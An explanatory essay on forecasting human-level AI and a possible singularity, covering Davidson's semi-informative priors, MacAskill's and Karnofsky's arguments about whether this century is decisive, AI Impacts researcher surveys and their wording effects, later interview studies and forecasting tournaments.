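Chalmers's "over one-half" was a judgement about where AI research was heading. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that Karnofsky then co-led, Tom Davidson explored what a forecaster could conclude without such a judgement. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built human-level AI. Davidson asked what probability this person should assign to success by a given date, defining success as programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

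The natural starting point is a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that every possible value of that chance was initially equally likely. This is equivalent to having already seen one success and one failure before starting to count. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is therefore 1/(*n* + 2).

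By the end of 2026, AI research will have gone 70 years without producing human-level AI, assuming none arrives in the last weeks of December. The rule then gives a chance of 1/72 for 2027. The chance of failure in all 74 years from 2027 through 2100 is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 144/145, which simplifies to 71/145, or 49 percent. The chance of success by 2100 is therefore about 51 percent.

Davidson thought this was much too high, because of what the rule implies about 1956. It gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first year of research and 91 percent in the first ten, and ambitious projects almost never go that fast. The answer also changes if the trials are longer or shorter. With trials of one month, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99 percent. He therefore replaced Laplace's rule with a more general one:

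chance of success in the next trial = 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

Here 1/*N* is the chance of success on the very first trial, and *n* is the number of failures so far. The remaining quantity, *v*, is the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. A small *v* suits someone who is very unsure how hard the problem is, and who should therefore learn a lot from each failure. Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1. Davidson preferred values of *v* between 0.5 and 1. When *v* is 1, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1), which gives these results:

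| Chance in the first year of research | Chance in 2027, after 70 failures | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 30% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 6% |

The table shows that researchers' decades of failure to build human-level AI are weak evidence that success is a long way off, although people often argue that it must be. If someone began with a yearly chance of 1 in 300, seventy years of failure would lower it only to 1 in 370. A very low estimate for this century has to come from believing, before anyone had tried, that the problem would probably take many hundreds or thousands of years.

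The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the first-year chance, for which Davidson had only rough evidence. Among technologies that serious scientific fields had set out to build, he found that eleven successful examples took a median of 75 years. Allowing for failures missing from such a list, he settled on a 25 percent chance of success in the first century of work, which corresponds to 1 in 300 for the first year. The rarity of developments that transform work and society suggested a chance below 1 in 130. Notable mathematical conjectures had been solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year, but he doubted that solving a conjecture was much like building human-level AI. He favoured a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and called all these arguments fairly weak.

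He also tried counting researchers' working years, or increases in computing power, instead of calendar years. Both were growing quickly, so the coming decades would contain a large share of all the effort ever made. Counting researchers' time raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4 percent to 8 percent, and counting computing power raised it to 15 percent. He then combined the methods, with a 10 percent initial weight on human-level AI being impossible. His final estimates were 8 percent by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 percent, and 20 percent by 2100, with a range of 5 to 35 percent. He calculated that the 2036 estimate would fall to 4.6 percent if human-level AI had not arrived by 2025.

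Davidson also tested how extra steps affect his estimate by modelling human-level AI as a set of separate achievements, all of them necessary. He kept the chance of success within the first hundred years the same. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300 in the original model, the chance by 2036 was 4.2 percent for one achievement, 5.4 percent for two and 6.9 percent for a hundred. The extra steps made early success less likely, which left more of the probability for later. This result depends on the person in isolation not knowing how many steps are already complete. Someone who knew that most of them remained would get a lower estimate.

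A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method by the research group Epoch AI, called the method "useless" because there is no clear-cut "first trial" with a sensible probability. A year of research indeed isn't much like a roll of the dice. Davidson answered that the trials are only a convenient way to spread probability over time. The important question is whether a claim such as "25 percent in the first hundred years" is reasonable, and that claim means the same whether a trial lasts a month or a year.

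A more important limitation is that the method doesn't account for partial progress. A year of great progress lowers the estimate exactly as much as a year with none, since both are years without human-level AI. Davidson deliberately left it to others to revise his results in light of what AI can do, and called them "semi-informative priors" because they use only a little general knowledge. They also cover only human-level AI. His 20 percent implies at least a 10 percent chance of a singularity only if human-level AI, should it come by 2100, has at least an even chance of leading to one before the century ends.

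### Whether this century is likely to be the decisive one

The philosopher William MacAskill arrived at a far lower starting point than Davidson by comparing this century with other centuries, rather than AI with other technologies. MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, considered the claim that this century offers the best opportunity to improve the very long-run future by acting directly. If civilization has a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting until stars stop forming in about a trillion years, the expected number of future centuries is at least a million. Only one century can be the most influential, so he put the prior probability that it is ours at 1 in a million, or 1 in 100,000 if it must fall in the first tenth of history.

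MacAskill thought the claim that we live at the most important moment in history was "fishy" as well as unlikely. Someone who reaches that conclusion should suspect their reasoning, just as someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it, even though every order of a shuffled pack is equally improbable. Early Christians, people in the Reformation and those who fought in the world wars could all have found good evidence that their own time was decisive. MacAskill supposed that people in an ordinary century would have a 1 percent chance of seeing evidence as strong as ours. That makes the evidence a hundred times more likely if the claim is true, which raises the claim's probability from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Raising it to 1 in 10 would take evidence about a hundred times stronger still. In a later version of the argument, *Are we living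 at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) concluded that the claim was "quite unlikely to be true".

A singularity this century would not necessarily make it the most influential century. People alive at the time might be unable to affect how it turns out, or later centuries might offer better opportunities. But one of the main reasons for thinking our time is decisive is that whoever controls the first superintelligence might permanently fix the values of civilization. Suppose someone gives this century a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most influential, and thinks a singularity would have a 50 percent chance of making it so. To be consistent, they can't put the probability of a singularity this century above 1 in 500. If they think a singularity would have only a 1 percent chance of making it so, the limit rises to 10 percent.

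Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, showed that dividing one by the expected length of the future gives the wrong prior. The correct method is to calculate the probability for each possible length and then average the results, weighted by how likely each length is. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that this century is the last and a 90 percent chance that a million centuries remain. The expected number is about 900,000, so dividing gives a chance of about 1 in 900,000 that ours is the most influential of those remaining. But if this century is the last, it is certain to be the most influential one left, so the correct average is slightly above 10 percent.

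MacAskill had already corrected his wording in 2020, explaining that he doubted we both live at the most influential time *and* have an enormous future ahead of us. In the example, the probability of both being true is still only about one in a million. Mogensen thinks this changes the subject, since many people who call our time decisive do so because humanity might not survive it. With the correction, MacAskill's prior also gives no reason to think a singularity that ended civilization is unlikely, because it would leave no enormous future.

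The world economy can't keep growing at its present rate for very long on a cosmic scale, which suggests that our era is unusual. According to *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, a summary of MacAskill's chapter, he was sympathetic to this point but replied that it only places the most important time somewhere in the next few thousand years. But 3,000 years is only 30 centuries, so someone who was sure that the decisive century was among them, and had no reason to favour any one, would start at about 3 percent, thousands of times higher than 1 in 100,000.

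### Tallinn's lottery

Tallinn had raised the same suspicion about his own beliefs seven years before MacAskill's post, in a talk at the 2012 Singularity Summit called *Why Now?*. He repeated a comparison he had heard from Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality. Someone who wins a lottery with a 10 percent chance of winning should be glad, but someone who wins with a chance of 10⁻⁶⁰ should assume that they have misunderstood the rules. Tallinn thought that living just before a singularity, perhaps the most important event since the Big Bang, looked like winning the second kind of lottery.

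MacAskill later concluded that the reasoning behind such a belief was probably wrong. Tallinn kept the belief and questioned the rules of the universe instead. He started from Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilizations die out before they can simulate their own history in detail, almost none of the civilizations able to do this choose to, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. Tallinn found the first two hard to believe.

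He then suggested why simulated people might find themselves in the early twenty-first century. Superintelligences in distant parts of the universe can't reach one another, because light is too slow, so they might look for company by simulating the ways other superintelligences could arise. To save computing power, a superintelligence would run one history up to its singularity, go back a step, change something and run it forward again, then go back two steps, and so on. Each early moment would be computed once and shared by many histories, while the number of different moments would grow exponentially toward the singularity. Most simulated people would then live shortly before a singularity, so it would not be surprising to find ourselves there.

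Tallinn presented this as a hypothesis and expected better ones to replace it. The hypothesis can't raise the probability of a singularity by itself, because it assumes that superintelligences exist and run simulations. At most, it removes a reason for doubt by explaining how a moment that looks extremely rare could be common.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz, one of Chalmers's commentators, turned the same idea into an objection. He argued that if a singularity is likely, we are probably simulated already, and our creators will probably destroy us before we become intelligent enough to threaten them. Chalmers replied that superintelligent beings would more likely run millions of simulations unwatched and collect the statistics at the end, so they would have little to fear from us. Nobody has evidence about how such beings would behave, so neither version is a good reason to change an estimate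 much.

### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

Karnofsky gave Tallinn no numbers in 2011, but he published several in 2021 in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He saw a more than 10 percent chance that by 2036 AI would be able to automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He put the chance at about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. If such AI arrived, he saw at least a 50 percent chance that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened, he saw at least a 50 percent chance that whatever replaced them could build a stable, galaxy-wide civilization.

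Like Nielsen's figure, his is a product of three probabilities. Two-thirds times a half is about 33 percent, and half of that is about 17 percent. These results roughly match the 15 to 30 percent chance he gave to this being the "most important century", a range whose two ends reflect different meanings of the phrase. The higher number is for a world that people no longer run, which is closer to a singularity than the event behind the lower number.

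Karnofsky admitted that he at first found such claims too wild to believe without extremely good arguments. He thought this reaction usually rests on a prior. When a founder says that a new company will be the next Google, for example, people think of the other founders who said the same. For the claim that this century is the most important, the obvious prior is one divided by the number of centuries. He calculated that humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the prior is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and if civilization lasts for billions of years, it is below 1 in 10 million.

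He argued that these figures treat our century as a random draw when we know that it is not. If humanity has billions of years ahead, we are among the earliest people, who are better placed than most to affect what follows. Civilization is only about 10,000 years old and has already produced computers and begun to explore the solar system. He thought it reasonable to expect a lasting galactic civilization to begin in the next 100,000 years. If the chance is spread evenly over those 1,000 centuries, each has about a 1 in 1,000 chance. His own estimate was still at least a hundred times higher than this, so he accepted that he had a burden of proof to meet.

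Part of Karnofsky's answer was Davidson's report. Serious work on AI is less than a century old, so the coming decades could contain much of all the effort ever made, and the report put the prior for human-level AI by 2100 at about 20 percent. Raising that to two-thirds takes evidence eight times more likely if such AI is coming by then than if it isn't, and evidence that strong is not hard to imagine. Karnofsky's companion article, *AI Timelines*, listed several other forecasts, including one of about 80 percent based on the computing power of the human brain. Moving from 1 in 1,000 to his 17 percent for a decisive century would take evidence about 200 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Starting from MacAskill's 1 in 100,000, the evidence would have to be about 20,000 times more likely.

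The two kinds of prior are hard to reconcile. If human-level AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2100, and this century has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being decisive, then the chance that the AI's arrival would make the century decisive is at most 0.5 percent. Anyone who finds that too low has to give up one of the two priors. Karnofsky gave up the one based on counting centuries, because some people will presumably live in the most important century, and he distrusted any reasoning that would reliably lead them to conclude that they didn't.

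## Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led several rounds of a survey of AI researchers since 2016. She and others have asked researchers when they expect human-level AI and, less often, how quickly superintelligence would follow. Karnofsky read Grace's survey as giving human-level AI about a 20 percent chance by 2036, 50 percent by 2060 and 70 percent by 2100, while Davidson's method, which is based on priors, gave only 20 percent by 2100.

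### How soon superintelligence would follow

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013 and published the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote to 549 people: participants in two conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in AI. Of these, 170 (31 percent) replied. The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and the median respondent gave it an even chance of existing by 2040. Respondents then estimated how likely it was that, once such a machine existed, machines would soon greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median estimates were 10 percent within two years and 75 percent within 30.

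The second figure depended heavily on who answered. The largest group, 72 respondents from a conference on artificial general intelligence, gave a median estimate of 90 percent for 30 years. The 29 respondents who were among the most-cited authors gave a median of 50 percent.

Grace's team avoided this problem by writing to everyone who had recently published at leading AI venues. It used two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and five conferences and a journal in 2023. Its definition of high-level machine intelligence is also much stricter. Unaided machines must be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", except for tasks such as jury service where being human is an advantage. The definition requires only that such machines be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts them.

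| Survey | Replies (response rate) | Even chance of human-level AI | Far better machines within 2 years of it | Within 30 years of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 10% | 75% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 10% | 60% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 10% | 60% |

For the last two columns, AI Impacts asked about machines "vastly better than humans" at all professions. The two-year estimate has stayed at 10 percent in every survey, despite differences in sample, definition and decade. Respondents thought a dramatic speedup in overall technological progress, for example tenfold, was more likely. In all three AI Impacts rounds, they gave it a median chance of 20 percent within two years of human-level AI and 80 percent within 30.

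Grace's team also asked whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct, and the median respondent gave it an "even chance". This is higher than the 20 percent, but the argument allows up to five years instead of two, and respondents could accept the argument without expecting an intelligence explosion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* concludes that the median participant did not overall expect one but took the possibility seriously.

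All these figures are conditional on human-level AI, so a rough overall estimate also needs the chance that it arrives in time. The 2023 respondents put the chance of human-level AI by 2047 at 50 percent, so the chance by 2070 must be at least that high. Multiplying this by the 60 percent chance that vastly better machines follow within 30 years gives at least a 30 percent chance that both happen by 2100. For the abrupt version, the chance of human-level AI by 2098 is between 50 and 100 percent, and multiplying by 10 percent gives 5 to 10 percent. Tallinn's "double digits" for a hard takeoff would then be at or above the top of that range.

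This arithmetic is crude. It combines the typical answers to two questions as if one person had given both, and it assumes that the speed of the transition doesn't depend on when it happens. It also relies on the date of 2047, which conflicts with the answers to another question in the same survey.

### All tasks or all occupations

In each round, Grace's team randomly assigned some respondents the question about "every task" and others a question about "full automation of labor". The second group estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The two events are almost the same. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and full automation should be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence.

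The answers were decades apart, in the wrong order:

| Round | Even chance, all tasks | Even chance, all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Each respondent answered only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the groups were random samples of the same population and should have had similar beliefs. Therefore, either at least one of the dates doesn't reflect what AI researchers think, or they have no settled view.

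*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* does not settle why the forecasts for occupations are 69 years later than those for tasks, but it points to two differences between the questions. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that scientific work continues without major disruption. People asked about occupations first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to go. The assumption about disruption can hardly explain a 69-year gap unless researchers expect science to collapse. The preliminary questions are a more plausible cause, because someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably set a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in the abstract. If so, the occupations group may have thought harder about the obstacles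 or focused too much on one difficult example, and the data are not enough to determine which.

Respondents' answers to the tasks question make human-level AI more likely than not this century, but their answers to the occupations question make it less likely than not. Using the occupations date in the earlier calculation puts the chance of human-level AI by 2070 below 50 percent. The chance of the slower route to superintelligence then falls from above 30 percent to below it, and the chance of the abrupt version falls below 5 percent. TheSUMMARY "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" reflects only the tasks question. The gap is much smaller for the 10 percent dates, which were 2027 for all tasks and 2037 for all occupations.

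### Naming a year or naming a probability

A second wording effect comes from how respondents were asked to express their uncertainty. Half of them estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being reached. The others estimated the probability of reaching it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace's team then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The headline year is when the average curve reaches 50 percent.

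Respondents with a clear view should give the same forecast whether they are asked for dates or probabilities. In 2023, those asked for dates put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, around 2040, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, around 2057. Asking for dates also produced earlier forecasts in 2016 and 2022. One possible reason is that asking for the year of a 90 percent chance assumes there is such a year, while people given a date can answer with a low probability. The published figure of 2047 combines both groups, so it falls between two answers that few respondents may actually hold.

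The team also tried to avoid asking about the distant future. It asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they began working in it, then projected that pace forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years from the tasks question and far from the 93 years for occupations. But each projection covers only one area, and some areas could reach human level long before AI as a whole does. The projections also assume a constant pace, although 60 percent of respondents said progress in their own area had accelerated and only 17 percent said it had been faster in the first half of their careers.

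### How much the answers move

The date by which surveyed researchers gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans at all tasks moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then another 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT during the second interval, and forecasters should respond to surprising evidence. But the systems behind ChatGPT had been improving for years, so part of the change should have come earlier if researchers had been following them closely.

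Question wording doesn't explain the shift toward shorter forecasts between 2022 and 2023. Even the 2023 framing that gave the later date produced a forecast of 34 years, compared with the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. The four publication venues added in 2023 don't explain the shift either, since researchers who published in them held similar opinions to the rest. Repeating the same survey questions can therefore reveal a change in researchers' expectations even if neither forecast date is very reliable.

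Some of the other changes look more like noise. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for all occupations moved 28 years later while the date for all tasks moved slightly earlier, and it is hard to think of evidence that should have caused both. By the later rounds, researchers had moved 15 of 18 narrower tasks from the 2016 survey to later dates. The much larger sample in 2023 made the average more precise, but individual forecasts still ranged from near-certainty within a few years to a slim chance by the end of the century.

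### Who answers, and what they know

About 85 percent of the people Grace's team contacted in 2023 did not take part. If people who expect a singularity were more likely to respond, the results will overstate how common that belief is. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes precautions against this. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and most respondents received about $50. Of those who answered one question, 95 percent reached the last page. Only about one in ten said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had thought about these impacts a little or very little, the median probability of human extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents.

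People who had barely considered the subject gave the same 5 percent estimate for extinction, so worried volunteers don't explain the figure. Their agreement also suggests that the estimate owes little to study, though it doesn't directly test the answers about dates or the intelligence explosion. The researchers also had little time to consider the subject during the survey. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) told them to expect to spend about 15 minutes on the whole questionnaire, whereas Tallinn and Karnofsky had spent six weeks on one part of the question without settling it.

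At least one of the known differences in response rates probably made the survey's date somewhat later than it would have been if everyone had replied. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to reply, and those who did reply expected human-level AI sooner. Some people also declined because of their opinions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the 2023 questions and declined to answer because he thought they assumed an existential threat. Grace knows of a few such cases and doubts that there are enough to change the results much.

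Dietterich's complaint has some support from a survey that let researchers name their own concerns. A team at University College London (UCL) asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* contrasts the replies with public alarm about existential risk. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that only 3 percent named that risk. But a researcher can give extinction a 5 percent probability and still worry more about false information, which 86 percent of Grace's respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. The UCL question measures what worries researchers most, so a low count for existential risk is compatible with almost any estimate of its probability. AI Impacts also puts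 the survey's response rate at only 4 percent.

Even a perfectly representative sample of AI researchers may not be good at forecasting. Researchers know how AI systems work and where they fail, but the arrival date of human-level AI also depends on investment, chip supply and politics, and few of them have practised turning such factors into probabilities. Grace and her co-authors make a similar point in their paper. Karnofsky compares relying on AI researchers alone to letting solar or oil companies forecast climate change, because they have part of the picture but forecasting is a different activity. Experts can also underestimate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on a more recent panel greatly underestimated near-term progress on a hard coding test.

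Grace makes a modest case for surveying researchers despite these problems. Governments have to act on some guess about AI, and the guesses of thousands of well-informed people are probably better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. The answers also refute the claim that nobody who works in AI takes these possibilities seriously, however the questions were worded. Only a minority of AI researchers expect superintelligence within two years of human-level AI, but the typical researcher does not treat the possibility as absurd.

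### After 2023

Researchers answered the last published AI Impacts survey in October 2023. They gave a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2027, which is now only weeks away. Grace ran a fourth round in 2024 and described its results as "coming soon" in October 2025. Since then, smaller, more specific studies and standing panels have largely replaced the big one-off poll. Members of these panels, such as the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, revise their forecasts as AI improves.

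Two surveys published in 2025 asked about human-level AI but not when it would arrive. In the UCL survey, 51 percent agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence and 24 percent disagreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). In a smaller AAAI survey, with 475 respondents, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. Someone who expects a further discovery could hold both majority views. The second result is evidence against an early singularity only if that discovery is far off. The meaning of "current approaches" also changes as developers add new methods to the old ones.

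In the most relevant study of this period, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers for reasons instead of dates. They invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who accepted. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had previously done so. Nine were academics, including three professors and five doctoral students, and the remaining five came from other companies and nonprofits.

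The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as the usual feedback loop of AI improving itself, but added that past a certain point the loop continues without people. Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said it would amplify other dangers, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

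The 20 of 25 researchers who called automating AI research a severe and urgent risk could still think a singularity improbable. They did not have to give a probability, and a risk can be severe and urgent even if its probability is 10 percent. The interviewers also counted any AI that could "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models as automating research, which requires far less than running a laboratory without people. In 16 interviews, researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth.

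The interviewees broadly agreed on how automation would begin. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of a research project, and finally runs whole projects. They disagreed about the last stage. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder. One doctoral student doubted that the language models of 2025 could produce ideas that change a whole field, partly because even experts can't recognize such ideas in advance. Two others thought the difficulty was in checking, because AI can generate thousands of ideas but someone has to find the few good ones. Researchers in 11 interviews also raised the supply of computing power, which some saw as an engineering problem and others as a possible physical limit.

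### Laboratories and universities

People at the leading companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research. Academics more often saw major obstacles and were more sceptical of explosive growth. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, and a scientist at a leading company thought change was already under way and would be gradual.

Company researchers and academics explained their disagreement differently. Company researchers said they had watched AI improve from the inside and had seen earlier arguments for its limits fail. Academics said that companies answer to investors and so have reason to exaggerate. Interviewees also described a selection effect, in which committed believers leave universities for the companies. That alone could produce the split, even if nobody changed their mind after joining a company.

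Academics also face pressure to express doubt. A professor said that academics who don't criticize an idea appear not to know enough about it. A doctoral student said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company scientist thought academics feared losing funding over it. Several company researchers, by contrast, said their managers encouraged such discussions. Academic doubt in 2025 therefore came partly from considered judgement and partly from lack of attention, and only considered judgement is evidence about whether an intelligence explosion is likely.

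First-hand experience deserves some weight because company researchers use systems that outsiders haven't seen, but people can misjudge even their own work. METR (2026), an organization that measures AI capabilities, recalls that people in its early-2025 study overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. When METR later surveyed people about how much AI increased the value of their work, its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had that finding in mind. If researchers inside a company feel that work is speeding up, the effect is worth measuring, but their impression is a weak substitute for measurement.

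The sample can't show how wide the split is, because it compares only seven current company researchers with nine academics, and the interviewers chose many of the 25 participants because they had published on self-improving AI or because other participants had recommended them. Field alone developed the categories for the answers, and used Anthropic's model Claude to sort people into the groups used in the study's charts. The interviews are good evidence of the reasons researchers give, but not of how many hold each view. Participants who knew researchers in China or Europe reported more scepticism there than in Silicon Valley, but this is second-hand.

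By 2026 the subject had become more respectable in universities. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, brought together prominent academics, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, scheduled a workshop on AI that improves itself. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes the idea as theoretical for over half a century and now the declared aim of several start-ups. Academics who once avoided the topic can discuss it with less risk to their reputations, so a repeat of the interviews might find a narrower gap even without new evidence about how fast AI can improve itself.

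In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition that warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. That is far more people than any interview study could reach, but a petition counts only those who agree with it. "A real risk" could also mean 5 percent to one signatory and 60 percent to another.

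In November 2026 a survey of AI researchers found that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. In 2023, only 35 percent of Grace's respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, while 39 percent preferred faster progress. This suggests growing unease, though the surveys asked different questions and may have reached different people. Support for slowing down also doesn't show that most researchers expect a singularity, because they may want a slower pace to avoid a small chance of catastrophe, or because of jobs and misinformation.

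## Forecasting tournaments and the record of past predictions

Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, whereas AI Impacts paid its survey respondents no more for good forecasts than for bad ones. Tournament organizers collect probabilities, wait to see what happens, and score everyone against the outcome. People who keep scoring well on short-range questions become known as superforecasters.

### How to score a probability

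A good scoring method gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe. One widely used method, the Brier score, subtracts the forecast probability from 1 if the event happens or from 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 30 percent likely. If she says so, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. If she says 10 percent to seem level-headed, or 50 percent to seem bold, her expected score rises to 0.25.

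With enough questions, organizers can also check whether events people call 30 percent likely happen about 30 percent of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms, with time horizons ranging from hours to years. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were consistently biased in some highly consequential areas.

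Most of the forecasters will be dead before anyone can score their predictions about 2100. Even then, one outcome would reveal little about who was right. *The Extinction Tournament* notes that human survival to 2100 would barely help distinguish a forecaster who gave AI-caused extinction a 3 percent chance from one who gave it 0.4 percent. Similarly, suppose one person gives a singularity by 2100 a 10 percent chance and another gives it 1 percent, and it doesn't happen. The sceptic had assigned that result a probability of 99 percent and the other person 90 percent, so it favours the sceptic by only 1.1 to 1. An observer who began undecided between them would end up 52 percent confident in the sceptic.

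*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes two partial solutions. The first is to find short-range questions whose answers should be early signs of the distant event. The second is reciprocal scoring, which randomly divides top forecasters into teams and rewards each team for predicting the other's median forecast. The scores are ready within days. If a team can't communicate with its rival but expects it to think carefully, its best strategy is to work out the most reasonable answer. But if both teams make the same mistake, both score well. Karger and colleagues call this method a "silver standard" and would trust it only where it reduces noise or bias, or helps predict real outcomes.

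### The 2022 tournament

The psychologist Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters, tried some of these ideas with his colleagues in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They worked in teams, explained their forecasts to one another and revised them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organizers offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and also predicted other participants' forecasts well.

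For human-level AI, the organizers needed someone to judge whether it had arrived. They asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. They also asked whether world output would ever exceed its previous record by more than 15 percent in a single year, which is half the usual threshold for explosive growth. Hadshar, who summarized these results with the Institute, gives the following medians:

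| Group | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 | Growth above 15% in some year by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 75% | 2.75% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 19% |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% | 25% |

The groups disagreed much more about growth than about AGI by 2100. If growth that fast requires AGI, and each row is treated as one person's beliefs, the superforecasters thought AGI had about a 4 percent chance of leading to it and the experts thought it had about a 22 percent chance. Most of the disagreement about a singularity was therefore about what would follow human-level AI. The samples were small, with around 30 superforecasters and no more than 15 experts answering the questions about AGI. Only five of those experts specialized in AI.

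The answers also depended on the wording, as they had in Grace's surveys. After the tournament, the organizers sent participants a questionnaire that repeated the growth question and also asked about "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as the same jump in output. The median superforecaster gave 3.8 percent for transformative AI by 2070 and 3 percent for the jump in output by 2100. The median expert gave 16 percent and 10 percent. At least some participants must have been inconsistent, because an event cannot be more likely by 2070 than by 2100. Perhaps the words "transformative AI" made people think about what AI might do, while the growth question made them think about economic history.

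Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to the format in which people give them. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who expressed the risk of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, gave answers about six orders of magnitude lower than people who used percentages. A member of the Institute's staff expected tournament participants to be less vulnerable to this effect, but nobody had tested them. The superforecasters' 2.75 percent is therefore stronger evidence that they thought very fast growth unlikely than of how unlikely they thought it.

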